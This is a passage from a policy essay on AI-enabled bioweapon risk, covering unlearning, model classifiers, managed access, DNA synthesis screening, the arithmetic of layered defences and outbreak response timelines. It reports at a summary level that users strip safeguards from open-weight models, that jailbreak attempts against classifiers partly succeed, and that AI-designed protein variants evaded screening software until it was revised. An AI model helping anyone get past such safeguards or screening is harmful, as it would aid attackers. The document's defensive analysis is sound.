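A developer can also remove hazardous material from its own training data. This needs no new institution and little money, but it makes the model less useful for designing vaccines against the viruses left out of the data. It also doesn't prevent another team from training a similar model on unfiltered data.

Developers can instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a method called unlearning. In one test, unlearning lowered a language model's score on questions about hazardous biology and left its general ability mostly intact. Chan and colleagues caution that a lower score does not prove the knowledge is gone. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, they ranked proposed safeguards by feasibility and likely impact, and five of the 12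 individual measures they chose involve unlearning or other ways of removing information.

Researchers have shown that users can undo a model's safeguards once it is freely available, so Chan and colleagues treat even new methods of locking weights as a supplement to other controls. A filter or unlearning can raise the skill and effort an attacker needs, which may be enough to stop a beginner, but neither justifies publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

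Testing before release is meant to identify those models. Evaluators check whether a biological model can predict or design dangerous traits, and they should also test the altered versions that users could make. But fewer than 2.5 per cent of biological model releases included such tests, according to Righetti and colleagues in GovAI's 2026 report on coding agents. The models are also often open. Chan and colleagues describe a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers mostly don't consider misuse when they decide what to publish.

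Tests of biological models can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may score well because it saw the test items in training, or because simple statistics such as the length of a sequence give away the answer. Chan and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's performance collapses when testers remove such shortcuts. A low score may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's abilities. Better tests cost more, and a university group may be unable to afford them.

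Regulators also need to know that a developer ran the test it reports. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove that a particular private model achieved a stated result without showing anyone the weights. Producing these proofs for large models still takes a lot of computation, and a proof would provide no evidence about abilities that the test missed.

A test protects the public only if the developer withholds a model that fails. Withholding the model prevents people from downloading it, but it does not stop a group that trains its own, since an attacker will skip the test or ignore the result.

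### Hosted models and managed access

Companies that keep their weights private have more options. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, then add classifiers, separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer and block dangerous material. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also required about 24 per cent more computing and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. The extra refusals are a small burden on the average user, but they probably fall mostly on biologists.

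Real customers have been harder to stop than those figures suggest. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, its filters let some sensitive research through, and one banned operator returned within days. Classifiers can detect dangerous topics more easily than they can identify users who intend harm.

Refusals are poorly suited to biological models. A chatbot receives a request in words that may reveal what the user wants, whereas a genome model receives a string of letters and continues it. It has no concept of purpose, so it has no basis for refusing. Even for language models, one set of tests found that whether a model refused was a poor guide to the risk of the protein sequences it produced. Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection must come from controls outside biological models. Dettman and colleagues accordingly call for classifiers that check the inputs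 and outputs of biological design tools, and for rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

AI agents need further limits because they can take actions as well as answer questions. Chan and colleagues would give an agent access only to the software its task requires, record every action and require a person to approve any step that could be dangerous. Tests should cover the agent together with its tools, since the two combined can do things the underlying model cannot.

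Managed access lets a company offer some abilities only to approved users, so it does not have to block a subject for everyone or allow it for anyone. According to Axios, Anthropic does not make protein design and other research abilities generally available in its most capable model. In principle, a scientist with a good reason can use them after checks on identity and purpose.

Managed access can be unfair, because checking for affiliation with a well-known institution favours scientists in rich countries over equally honest ones elsewhere. Academic developers also have little incentive to offer it. Hosting a model costs money for years, and hiring committees that now give credit for open-source software may give none for a restricted service.

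All of these controls fail once an attacker has the weights. Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential safeguard because monitoring, output checks and the power to cut off a user all depend on it. Hosted safeguards are still worth having as long as private models are more capable than open ones, because they deny attackers the best help available.

### Synthesis screening

A person with a private model and a harmful design still has only a computer file. Turning that file into a physical agent usually means ordering DNA or RNA, so the supplier is in a good position to intervene. A careful supplier compares the order with known dangerous sequences and verifies that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible reason for the order. Trained staff then review anything suspicious.

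Screening orders costs legitimate research very little. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year and flag 1 per cent of them, and that each flagged order takes two hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour. The reviews would cost $1 million, or $1 an order. The figures are invented, but the cost would have to be many times higher to matter to most laboratories. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens bear more of the burden, because a large share of their orders will need review.

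Coverage is a bigger problem than cost. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. If they catch 95 per cent of dangerous orders, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 76 per cent chance of being stopped, but a buyer who deliberately chooses a supplier that does not screen has no chance of being stopped. Extending screening to the remaining fifth of the market would therefore do more against a careful attacker than improving existing members' software.

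The law does not yet require such coverage in the main markets:

| Jurisdiction | Legal position |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 federal framework tied screening to government research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline |
| United Kingdom | The government published guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but following it is voluntary |
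| European Union | The proposed Biotech Act would make suppliers check orders and customers, but it is not yet law |

The American approach leaves a gap even when it works as intended, because it depends on federal funding and private buyers don't need a federal grant. The Belfer Center notes that screening does not bind the whole private market. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, since each company sees only its own orders. A legal duty on every supplier and every maker of synthesis machines would be simpler, and honest companies would no longer lose business to less careful rivals.

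Screening also has to keep up with AI design. In October 2025 *Science* published a study, led by Microsoft researchers, in which AI tools produced variants of harmful proteins that existing screening software did not reliably detect. The researchers told suppliers and authorities privately before publishing, and the developers revised the software. Detection then improved substantially but remained imperfect. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so they could not tell how many of the variants would actually have been harmful.

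The case is encouraging because defenders found the weakness first and only a few organisations had to fix it. The team also put its most sensitive data under managed access, so that other defenders could check the work without the data becoming a guide for attackers. But a fix protects only the suppliers that install it, and it may not last. Chan and colleagues report that in a later evaluation of four screening systems, some of the updated tools could detect the proteins of concern. The evaluators warned that stronger tools would soon be needed as protein design progressed.

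Chan and colleagues attribute several weaknesses of screening to software that looks for similarity to known hazards instead of predicting what a sequence would do. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly argues that static lists will not be enough once novel organisms are easy to design. It recommends more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that could set technical standards for screening. Predicting function is much harder than matching a list, and a screening tool that does it well would need protection, because an attacker could use it to check a design.

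Companies may worry about showing their designs to outsiders. SecureDNA, a screening system, addresses this by comparing an order with a database of hazards without revealing either to the other side. Dettman and colleagues propose adding information about where a design came from, such as the logs of the software that produced it. Someone with a private model could not supply a trustworthy log. A supplier could treat the missing log as a reason to examine the order more closely, without necessarily refusing it.

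Desktop synthesis machines weaken screening because no outside supplier sees the order. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening into the machines, protect it against tampering and require users to identify themselves. This would be much easier while few laboratories own the machines.

### Contract and automated laboratories

Many companies pay contract laboratories to do their experiments, and cloud laboratories offer a similar service with robots. An attacker without practical skill could try to hire either kind of laboratory to do the work. Operators can verify customers, ask what an experiment is for, keep records and have a biologist approve the plan before work starts.

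Automation makes this control more important. Chan and colleagues report that a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly using programs written by a language model, and that another AI system looked after cells about as well as people do. Beginners in the 2025 trial often failed at these tasks. If a robot can do this work, an attacker's remaining obstacle may be getting its operator to accept the job.

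There is almost no evidence about how well laboratory operators check their customers. Better checks would be cheap, since operators already need to know who is paying and whether the work is safe for their staff. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because a drug company may not want a contractor to know what an experiment is for. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants monitoring that covers cloud laboratories and desktop machines as well as synthesis companies. Without it, stricter rules for DNA suppliers could move suspicious business to a laboratory that makes its own DNA.

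Older rules cover dangerous pathogens and toxins themselves. American laboratories must register with the government before they possess certain ones, and staff who handle them must pass a security assessment. Dettman and colleagues list enforcing such existing protections among their priorities. Batalis (2024) argues in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that these protections also merit investment because pathogens can already do great harm without AI. A good physical control would be useful even if AI turned out to add little to the danger.

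Oversight of laboratories still works against an attacker with a private AI model, unless the attacker also has a laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo built its own laboratory. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender was a scientist whom the army trusted with anthrax. Identity checks would not have stopped someone whose job gave them a legitimate reason to handle it.

### Blocking individuals and deterring states

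RAND's report of August 2026, summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), assesses which attackers each control can stop. It covers only events about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and focuses on preventing a release. It describes six types of attacker, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose science is close to America's.

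Its nine measures fall into four classes:

- **Managing information** limits access to the most dangerous data, tools and model abilities.
- **Disrupting access to materials** makes it harder to turn a design into an agent.
- **Detecting misuse** looks for warning signs while a plot is still under way.
- **Deterrence** persuades attackers that they would fail or suffer for trying.

The first two classes work best against a lone person with little training, who depends on help and supplies from others. A state has its own experts, laboratories and suppliers, so other governments mostly have to deter it. Groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. RAND counts readiness for an outbreak as part of deterrence, because an attack that would achieve little is less tempting. That reasoning applies much better to a state with military aims than to a cult that wants the world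 to end.

The distinction matters for AI policy because a capable open-weight model gives the lone attacker much of the information that the first class of measures is meant to withhold. Prevention then depends more on controlling materials. A government that invests only in deterrence leaves the least skilled attackers free to try.

Detection may have the most room for improvement, because AI companies, DNA suppliers and public agencies each see only part of what a person is doing. Suppose that one customer in a million is planning an attack, and that half of attackers but only one in a thousand ordinary customers do something suspicious on an AI service. Investigators who followed up every case would face 2,000 innocent people for each attacker. If a DNA supplier had an independent warning sign that was equally accurate, and investigators followed up only people who triggered both signs,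 they would face four innocent people for each attacker.

The real improvement would be smaller, because a virologist who studies dangerous viruses may trigger both signs for the same innocent reason. Sharing records also exposes scientists' unpublished work and customers' private conversations, so lawmakers would need to specify what companies may share and when. An attacker using a downloaded model would trigger no warning at an AI company.

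According to ScholarPeer, several of the nine measures are weaker if the United States acts alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. RAND's conclusion that no single measure is enough is well supported. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) likewise reports that audits of language models have consistently found each layer of protection insufficient by itself. These findings do not show that several imperfect layers add up to a good defence.

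### When layers multiply protection

Supporters of layered defence often multiply the layers' failure rates. If two controls each stop 90 per cent of attackers, the first misses 10 per cent and the second misses 10 per cent of those, which leaves 1 per cent. The calculation is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that getting past the first control says nothing about a person's chance of getting past the second. In general,

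share that gets past both = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share that each control misses and r is the correlation between their failures. With q at 10 per cent, the result is 1 per cent when r is 0, 5.5 per cent when r is 0.5, and 10 per cent when r is 1. In the last case the second control adds nothing.

Failures of different controls are likely to be correlated because attackers differ in skill. Suppose that 90 per cent of attackers are beginners and 10 per cent are experts, and that failures are independent within each group. Each control stops 98 per cent of the beginners but only 18 per cent of the experts, which is 90 per cent of all attackers.

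| Number of controls | Share that gets through if all failures are independent | Share that gets through with beginners and experts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 6.8% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.5% |

After two controls, over 99 per cent of the people who remain are experts. A third control of the same kind would add little, although it would perform as well as the first two in a test on typical attackers. A measure that stopped half of the experts and no beginners would help more, cutting the 6.8 per cent to about 3.4 per cent.

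Controls can also share a technical weakness. Two screening programs from different companies will tend to miss the same sequences if both look for similarity to known hazards. Similarly, if an AI company and a DNA supplier both trust anyone with a university post, a dishonest researcher who has one will pass both checks. A DNA supplier that already screens orders against a list of known hazards would gain more protection from a program that predicts a sequence's function than from a second list, even if the program were less accurate than the second list.

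Open-weight models remove some layers of control completely. Suppose a hosted model's safeguards and synthesis screening each stop 90 per cent of attackers independently. An attacker who uses a downloaded model faces only the synthesis screening. If all attackers use the hosted model, 1 per cent get through. This rises to 5.5 per cent if half of them use a downloaded model instead, and to 9.1 per cent if nine in ten do. As more attackers switch to downloaded models, overall protection can fall even if a company improves its classifiers every month.

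The claim that a control stops 90 per cent is also ambiguous, because it could mean 90 per cent of people or of attempts. If it means attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Two such layers, if independent, reduce that to about 10 per cent, which is still ten times the chance of getting through both in a single attempt. An attacker can try again after a refusal that has no consequences, whereas a blocked order that leads to a police inquiry may end the plot. Reporting serious cases can therefore reduce the risk more than a slightly better filter would.

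Regulators could measure how much failures overlap by running the same harmless test cases through several controls and recording which cases get past all of them. The testers should include people with expert knowledge and genuine credentials, since attackers with both are the most likely to defeat every layer. Without such results, planners should claim no more protection than that provided by the strongest layer that an attacker with a private model would still have to pass.

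## Whether protections can be ready before the capability spreads

An attacker with a private AI model still needs DNA and a laboratory, but governments need years to put controls on either. A company can add a filter to its chatbot in weeks, but the filter won't stop an attacker who can freely download a similar model. Whether the slower controls arrive in time depends on the adaptation buffer, the gap between the first clear warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes this buffer and urges governments to use it to prepare for the ability to spread instead of trying to prevent that forever.

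### Why permanent restriction gets harder

Toner agrees that terrorists would use capable AI, that society cannot reliably stop them at present, and that a single attack could kill millions, but disputes that governments should therefore keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely. The level of capability needed to help a beginner create a known virus stays the same, so the cost of building a model that can do it keeps falling. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

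Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator will accept a 5 per cent chance each year that at least one developer leaks or publishes a dangerous model. If there are five developers, each can have about a 1 per cent chance of doing so, but if there are 500, the limit falls to about 0.01 per cent. The regulator would have to supervise a hundred times as many organisations and make each one a hundred times less likely to leak or publish such a model. This is why Toner expects permanent restriction to become both more invasive and less effective.

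The argument does not apply to controls on the frontier. Chip export limits can reduce the number of groups able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

### Restriction by one country or two

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, defend the approach that Toner rejects. They propose that governments track advanced chips, companies guard the weights of dangerous models, and developers build in safeguards that keep a model from helping attackers. They would also ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

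Chip tracking will become less useful against terrorists as training an equally capable model takes fewer chips. The ban on publication should remain useful for longer, because most developers obey the law, but it binds only developers in countries that adopt it. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that AI companies could keep out a superpower's spies, so their plan is mainly a defence against terrorists and criminals. They believe the United States and China share an interest in that defence.

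The November 2025 essay that compares AI with cryptography takes this shared interest much further. It suggests that the United States and China keep the most powerful systems for themselves and jointly prevent everyone else from building them, for example by controlling the supply of AI chips. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and the arrangement would preserve both countries' lead over other states. The essay points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear and biological weapons, although they were more divided than the United States and China are now.

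The biological part of that precedent is weak because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and still ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The nuclear part is stronger, but inspectors can look for enrichment plants, whereas a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy and hide. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also took more than eight years, from the United Nations' call for it in December 1961 to its entry into force in March 1970. Even if an AI treaty took half as long, open-weight models would probably have passed today's best private models years before it came into force.

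A smaller agreement could be quicker to reach. Each country could require its developers to run the same biological test and wait a year before publishing the weights of a model that fails it. That would cover most of the leading open-weight developers without giving two governments a monopoly.

Any lasting restriction gives a great deal of power to whoever enforces it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, suggests that a measure needs special justification if it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A serious attempt to keep capable models from the public would probably do all three. Governments would have to restrict online access to private models as well as open weights, and might end up deciding what research people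 can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

The two-country proposal would let governments hold this power but divide control of it among many people, as with nuclear weapons, so that no small group could abuse it. That might prevent a coup, but it would do little to protect citizens whose whole government abused its position, or countries outside the agreement. A one-year delay for models that fail a published test carries much less risk of such abuse, because it is narrow and it expires.

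### Resilience as the alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore argue that resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, should become central to managing AI risks, and they call it the most neglected defence today. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case, noting that many existing approaches try to change how companies develop and release models.

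For biology, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI. The essay calls restriction brittle because it relies on a single barrier, which one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could destroy.

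Resilience has a weakness too, because it needs many organisations to act. Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, which is slowly. But this also delays defenders, and the Knight essay concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

The two camps' positions are more alike than their slogans. Toner supports short delays to open releases and has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. Screening DNA orders is also a restriction, but on materials instead of models. The remaining dispute is mostly about how long to restrict models and whether defenders would use the extra time.

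### The lead-time test

Whether the buffer is long enough is partly a scheduling problem. An assessor lists the protections that would have to be in place, estimates how long each one takes, and works out which can proceed at the same time. The longest chain of steps that must happen in order determines when the whole set is ready:

time exposed = longest chain − buffer

A full list would include measures for detection, response and tracing an attack to its source, all of which the Belfer Center treats alongside prevention. Here is a shorter one with invented lead times:

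| Protection | Steps that must happen in order | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Better filters on hosted models | Build and test (3 months) | 3 months |
| A shared delay for open releases | Negotiate (4), agree on tests (4) | 8 months |
| A stockpile of masks | Win a budget (8), sign contracts (4), manufacture (8) | 20 months |
| A screening rule for all DNA suppliers | Pass a law (12), write standards (9), certify suppliers (9) | 30 months |

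Different people do this work, so all four projects can start on the same day and be finished in 30 months, instead of the 61 they would take one after another. If the buffer is 12 months, the public is exposed for 18 months without the screening rule.

The full set of protections would be ready sooner only if the screening project were shorter. If officials wrote the technical standards while the legislature debated the law, the screening rule would take 21 months and the gap would shrink to nine months. Making the masks faster would give some protection sooner but would not close the gap. Staff shortages can lengthen the schedule again, because two projects that need the same few experts cannot really run in parallel.

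Attackers also need time to prepare. Suppose a group needs a year of work after it downloads a model, and orders its DNA halfway through. The screening rule would then need to take effect by month 18, so it would be 12 months late instead of 18. The masks would be needed by month 24, and they would be ready by then. Protections that act late in a plot therefore have more time than the buffer alone suggests, although defenders would have less extra time against a group that had already set up a laboratory.

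A late protection can still be worth having. In this example, the dangerous model is widely available for nine of the ten years after the warning. A rule that starts in month 30 covers seven and a half of those nine years, or 83 per cent. If a rule fails the test, that is a reason to speed it up or slow the spread rather than abandon it.

### What happened after the warnings of 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had already begun. In April, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published a virology test, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 outscored the experts on it. In May, Anthropic decided to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly. April 2025 is therefore a reasonable start date for the buffer.

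The end date is less certain because published measurements of how far open-weight models lag do not cover virology separately. If the lag in virology is four to ten months, as it is for general ability, an open-weight model matched o3 in virology between August 2025 and February 2026.

But beginners who used o3 in the 2025 laboratory trial got poor results, so the model may not have been good enough to be dangerous. A more cautious starting point is June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and said that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The table compares both dates with October 2027, when the new American policy on synthesis screening takes full effect.

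| Start of the buffer | When open-weight models would catch up | Time exposed before October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | 20 to 26 months |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | October 2026 to April 2027 | 6 to 12 months |

The policy is late under either assumption. The second row is less certain because open-weight developers may take longer to match a model as strong as Mythos 5.

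Other protections arrived at very different speeds:

| Protection | First formal step | Takes effect | Time from first step | Time from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 years | 4 months |
| California's law on frontier models | An earlier bill, February 2024 | January 2026 | 1.9 years | 9 months |
| US screening for federally funded buyers | Expert recommendation, December 2006 | October 2027 | 20.8 years | 30 months |
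| EU screening law | Proposal, December 2025 | After adoption, expected in 2027 | Over a year | At least 21 months |

Companies were the fastest to introduce protections. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had added new biological safeguards to its latest models and that xAI had promised virology safeguards for future versions of Grok. An attacker using a downloaded model avoids these safeguards. Synthesis screening would still apply, but it has taken the longest to introduce.

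The EU's duties came into force four months after the warning only because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act four years before the warning. The original proposal barely covered general-purpose models, and legislators added duties for them before the bill passed. The Act also delayed the power to fine developers of these models until August 2026. A broad law already under way can thus address a new danger much sooner than one started from nothing, even if enforcement takes longer.

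### Twenty years of synthesis screening

In 2002 American scientists made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Four years later, a reporter for The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that follow them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because it was easy to update and did not require a new regulator, and they published it in 2010.

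These were sensible reasons, but they would have applied equally in any year without an attack. Governments usually wait for proof of harm before they regulate, which normally protects people from needless rules. Waiting works badly when the first clear proof could be a pandemic. Epstein and colleagues describe the history of American screening as a series of reactive steps.

The federal framework of 2024 set dates for a binding rule. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025 and a stricter second stage on 13 October 2026. President Trump ordered a replacement nine days after the first date. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline.

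The replacement is stronger in several ways. Government scientists will test the screening software, DNA synthesis machines will have to block jobs that the software has not approved, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the replacement will reach full strength a year later than the old framework would have. Whether the improvements justify the delay depends on how much dangerous capability spreads in that year, and nobody seems to have worked this out in advance.

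A future president could revise this policy too. A law would be harder to undo, and it could cover private buyers, who account for an estimated 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced such a bill in January 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027, with binding rules due within a year. Even on that schedule, the rules might not cover the whole American market until 2028, about three years after the first warnings.

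Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. The increase shows growing political interest, but many of the 18 were letters, reports and bills that did not pass, and none required every supplier to screen orders. The time until suppliers have to comply is therefore a better measure of readiness than the number of federal actions.

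### Staff, money and borders

The new policy gives most of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology but does not guarantee funding for it. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but says the institute has a lot to do in very little time, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt expects a large extra workload for biosafety officers at universities. The institute's work is part of the longest series of dependent steps in the schedule, since suppliers cannot use verified software until someone has verified it. A few more testers there could therefore help the whole policy take effect sooner.

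Staff and budget cuts at the US health department have also stalled important biosecurity work, according to Mehta and Hopkins. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. The Knight essay offers a political explanation for such neglect. Resilience requires Congress and many agencies to work together, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies, and voters may find it satisfying to see the companies bear the burden.

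National rules also apply only within a country's borders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the world's 700 or more DNA suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. China and India have no national screening policies, although some large Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, about five years after the warnings of 2025.

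National borders limit rules on AI models more than rules on DNA. An American law cannot make a Chinese company delay an open-weight release, and a single release makes the model available worldwide. But a country that requires its DNA suppliers to screen orders makes an attack there harder, wherever the attacker's model came from. Mehta and Hopkins add that American buyers make up 30 to 40 per cent of the market for synthetic DNA. If every supplier that sells to American buyers had to screen, screening could cover about half of the world's orders, because suppliers would probably screen their other customers' orders too.

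### Making the buffer longer

The buffer grows if the ability spreads later or the warning comes earlier. Toner supports both, and values the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while.

Delays to open releases work only if the fastest publishers join in. Suppose that five developers could each publish a dangerous open-weight model, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 15 months after the warning. If the first waits an extra year, the buffer grows from six months to eight, because the second developer publishes then. If all five wait an extra year, it grows to 18 months. An agreement among a handful of companies could therefore add much more time than a single responsible company acting alone. The agreement would also have to include new developers as training costs fell.

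Better security for model weights prevents a thief from ending the buffer early. It matters most just after a new capability appears, when outsiders can get it only by stealing a model. Security at the original company matters less as other developers catch up on their own.

Earlier forecasts may be the least burdensome option. TIME reports that the major AI companies received the results of the virology test months before the public heard of them. If the officials who write screening rules had received them too, they could have started work months earlier without anyone delaying a model. Regular trials of how much AI helps people in the laboratory would also give more warning. Early forecasts are wrong more often, though, and even experts can raise false alarms, as the failed predictions about beginners in 2025 show.

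In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This keeps new abilities away from ordinary customers, including anyone who would copy a model by training on its answers. It also gives Anthropic time to test a model before the public can use it, so a warning could come well before release. But the pause does not affect models already available, and competitors can still release theirs.

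Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A training delay gives defenders more time to finish projects they have already started, but it does not lengthen the buffer between the warning and the spread, because it postpones both. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

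### When the buffer is very short

Toner concedes that preparation might fail if AI advances very quickly. Several new threats could arrive at once, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes published models far more capable. Such a technique would leave no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights. A ban on future releases would also come too late to keep that ability from them.

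Protections would help only if they were in place before the capability spread. A government that expects a 12-month buffer and needs 30 months to make a rule has to start 18 months before any clear warning, based on a forecast that may be wrong. It can limit the cost of a false alarm by doing the slow but cheap work first, such as hiring testers, writing technical standards and drafting the law. The expensive duties on companies could then wait until a test result triggers them.

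## Whether an outbreak response could keep up

Some attacks would probably get past every control on models, data and DNA. The harm would then depend on whether governments, scientists and health workers could respond faster than the disease spread. In 2020 scientists developed a COVID-19 vaccine in 326 days, faster than any vaccine before it, but by then countries had recorded more than 65 million cases. Many governments have since endorsed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, drugs and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

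### The response step by step

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, has worked out how the mission might succeed. The vaccine development times in this table come from CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) and start from 11 January 2020, when scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus.

| Step | COVID-19 | Current target |
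|---|---|---|
| Detect the outbreak | The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of it on 31 December 2019, weeks after the first known patients fell ill | Seven days, under a widely used international target |
| Identify the pathogen | Scientists published the genome 11 days after the WHO heard | No separate target |
| Design a vaccine | A few days | Two days, if a prototype already exists |
| Make the first batch | Day 42 | About day 30 |
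| Test and authorise it | First human dose on day 63, first authorisation by a leading regulator on day 326 | 60 days of testing and 10 for authorisation |
| Manufacture at scale | Began during the trials | Ready to start by day 100 |
| Deliver it | First dose outside a trial on day 332. Israel, one of the fastest countries, then took about two months to give half its people a dose | Between days 100 and 200, in a proposal that CEPI cites |

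The mission also aims for clinics to have an approved rapid test and a first drug treatment authorised for emergencies by day 100, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). The 100 days start only when officials recognise the threat, so a country could meet every target and still lose weeks beforehand.

Testing took up most of the time needed to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine after about two months, then needed another nine months to get it authorised. Even so, the final stage of testing took only about four months for the first COVID-19 vaccines, compared with 26 to 48 months for a typical vaccine.

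CEPI estimates that vaccine developers could cut the total time to between 250 and 300 days by combining the best practices of 2020, and still run a full trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease. Reaching 100 days would require regulators to authorise a vaccine for the people at highest risk as soon as it produced a good immune response, and to collect evidence of protection afterwards. China allowed emergency use of Sinopharm's vaccine without results from a full trial, but only on day 193.

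The remaining time savings would have to come from work done before the outbreak. Fewer than 30 virus families are known to cause disease in people, so CEPI wants scientists to develop and test prototype vaccines for the most dangerous ones. It also wants standing networks of trial sites and factories that can switch products within days. CEPI would use the fastest route only in a severe outbreak, because early authorisation carries safety risks. For some pathogens there may be no vaccine to authorise, just as decades of work have produced none for HIV.

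### The race between spread and response

If nothing slows an outbreak, the number of cases after t days is the starting number multiplied by 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time in days. The table shows how many cases each initial case would lead to.

| Doubling time | After 100 days | After 250 days | After 326 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 million | More than the world's population | More than the world's population |
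| 10 days | 1,000 | 34 million | 6.5 billion |
| 20 days | 32 | 5,800 | 81,000 |

If cases double every five days, they grow about a millionfold before even a vaccine developed in 100 days is ready. If early measures lengthen the doubling time to ten days, cases grow only about a thousandfold in the same period. Slowing the spread in the first weeks can therefore matter more than finishing the vaccine a month sooner.

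Real outbreaks don't keep growing this fast. People stay at home when they see others fall ill, and governments close schools or trace contacts. Infected people also tend to meet the same friends and relatives, many of whom have already caught the disease, and those who recover are usually immune for a time. Reported COVID-19 cases rose from 41 in Wuhan when the genome came out to 65 million by day 326. That implies an average doubling time of about 16 days, though testing missed many infections at both dates.

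The reduction in transmission needed to slow an outbreak is surprisingly small. The doubling time is roughly

d = g × ln 2 / ln R

where g is the number of days between one infection and the next, and R is the average number of people each case infects. If g is five days and R is 2, the doubling time is five days. Cutting R by 29 per cent, to 1.41, raises the doubling time to ten days. Cutting it by half stops the growth altogether.

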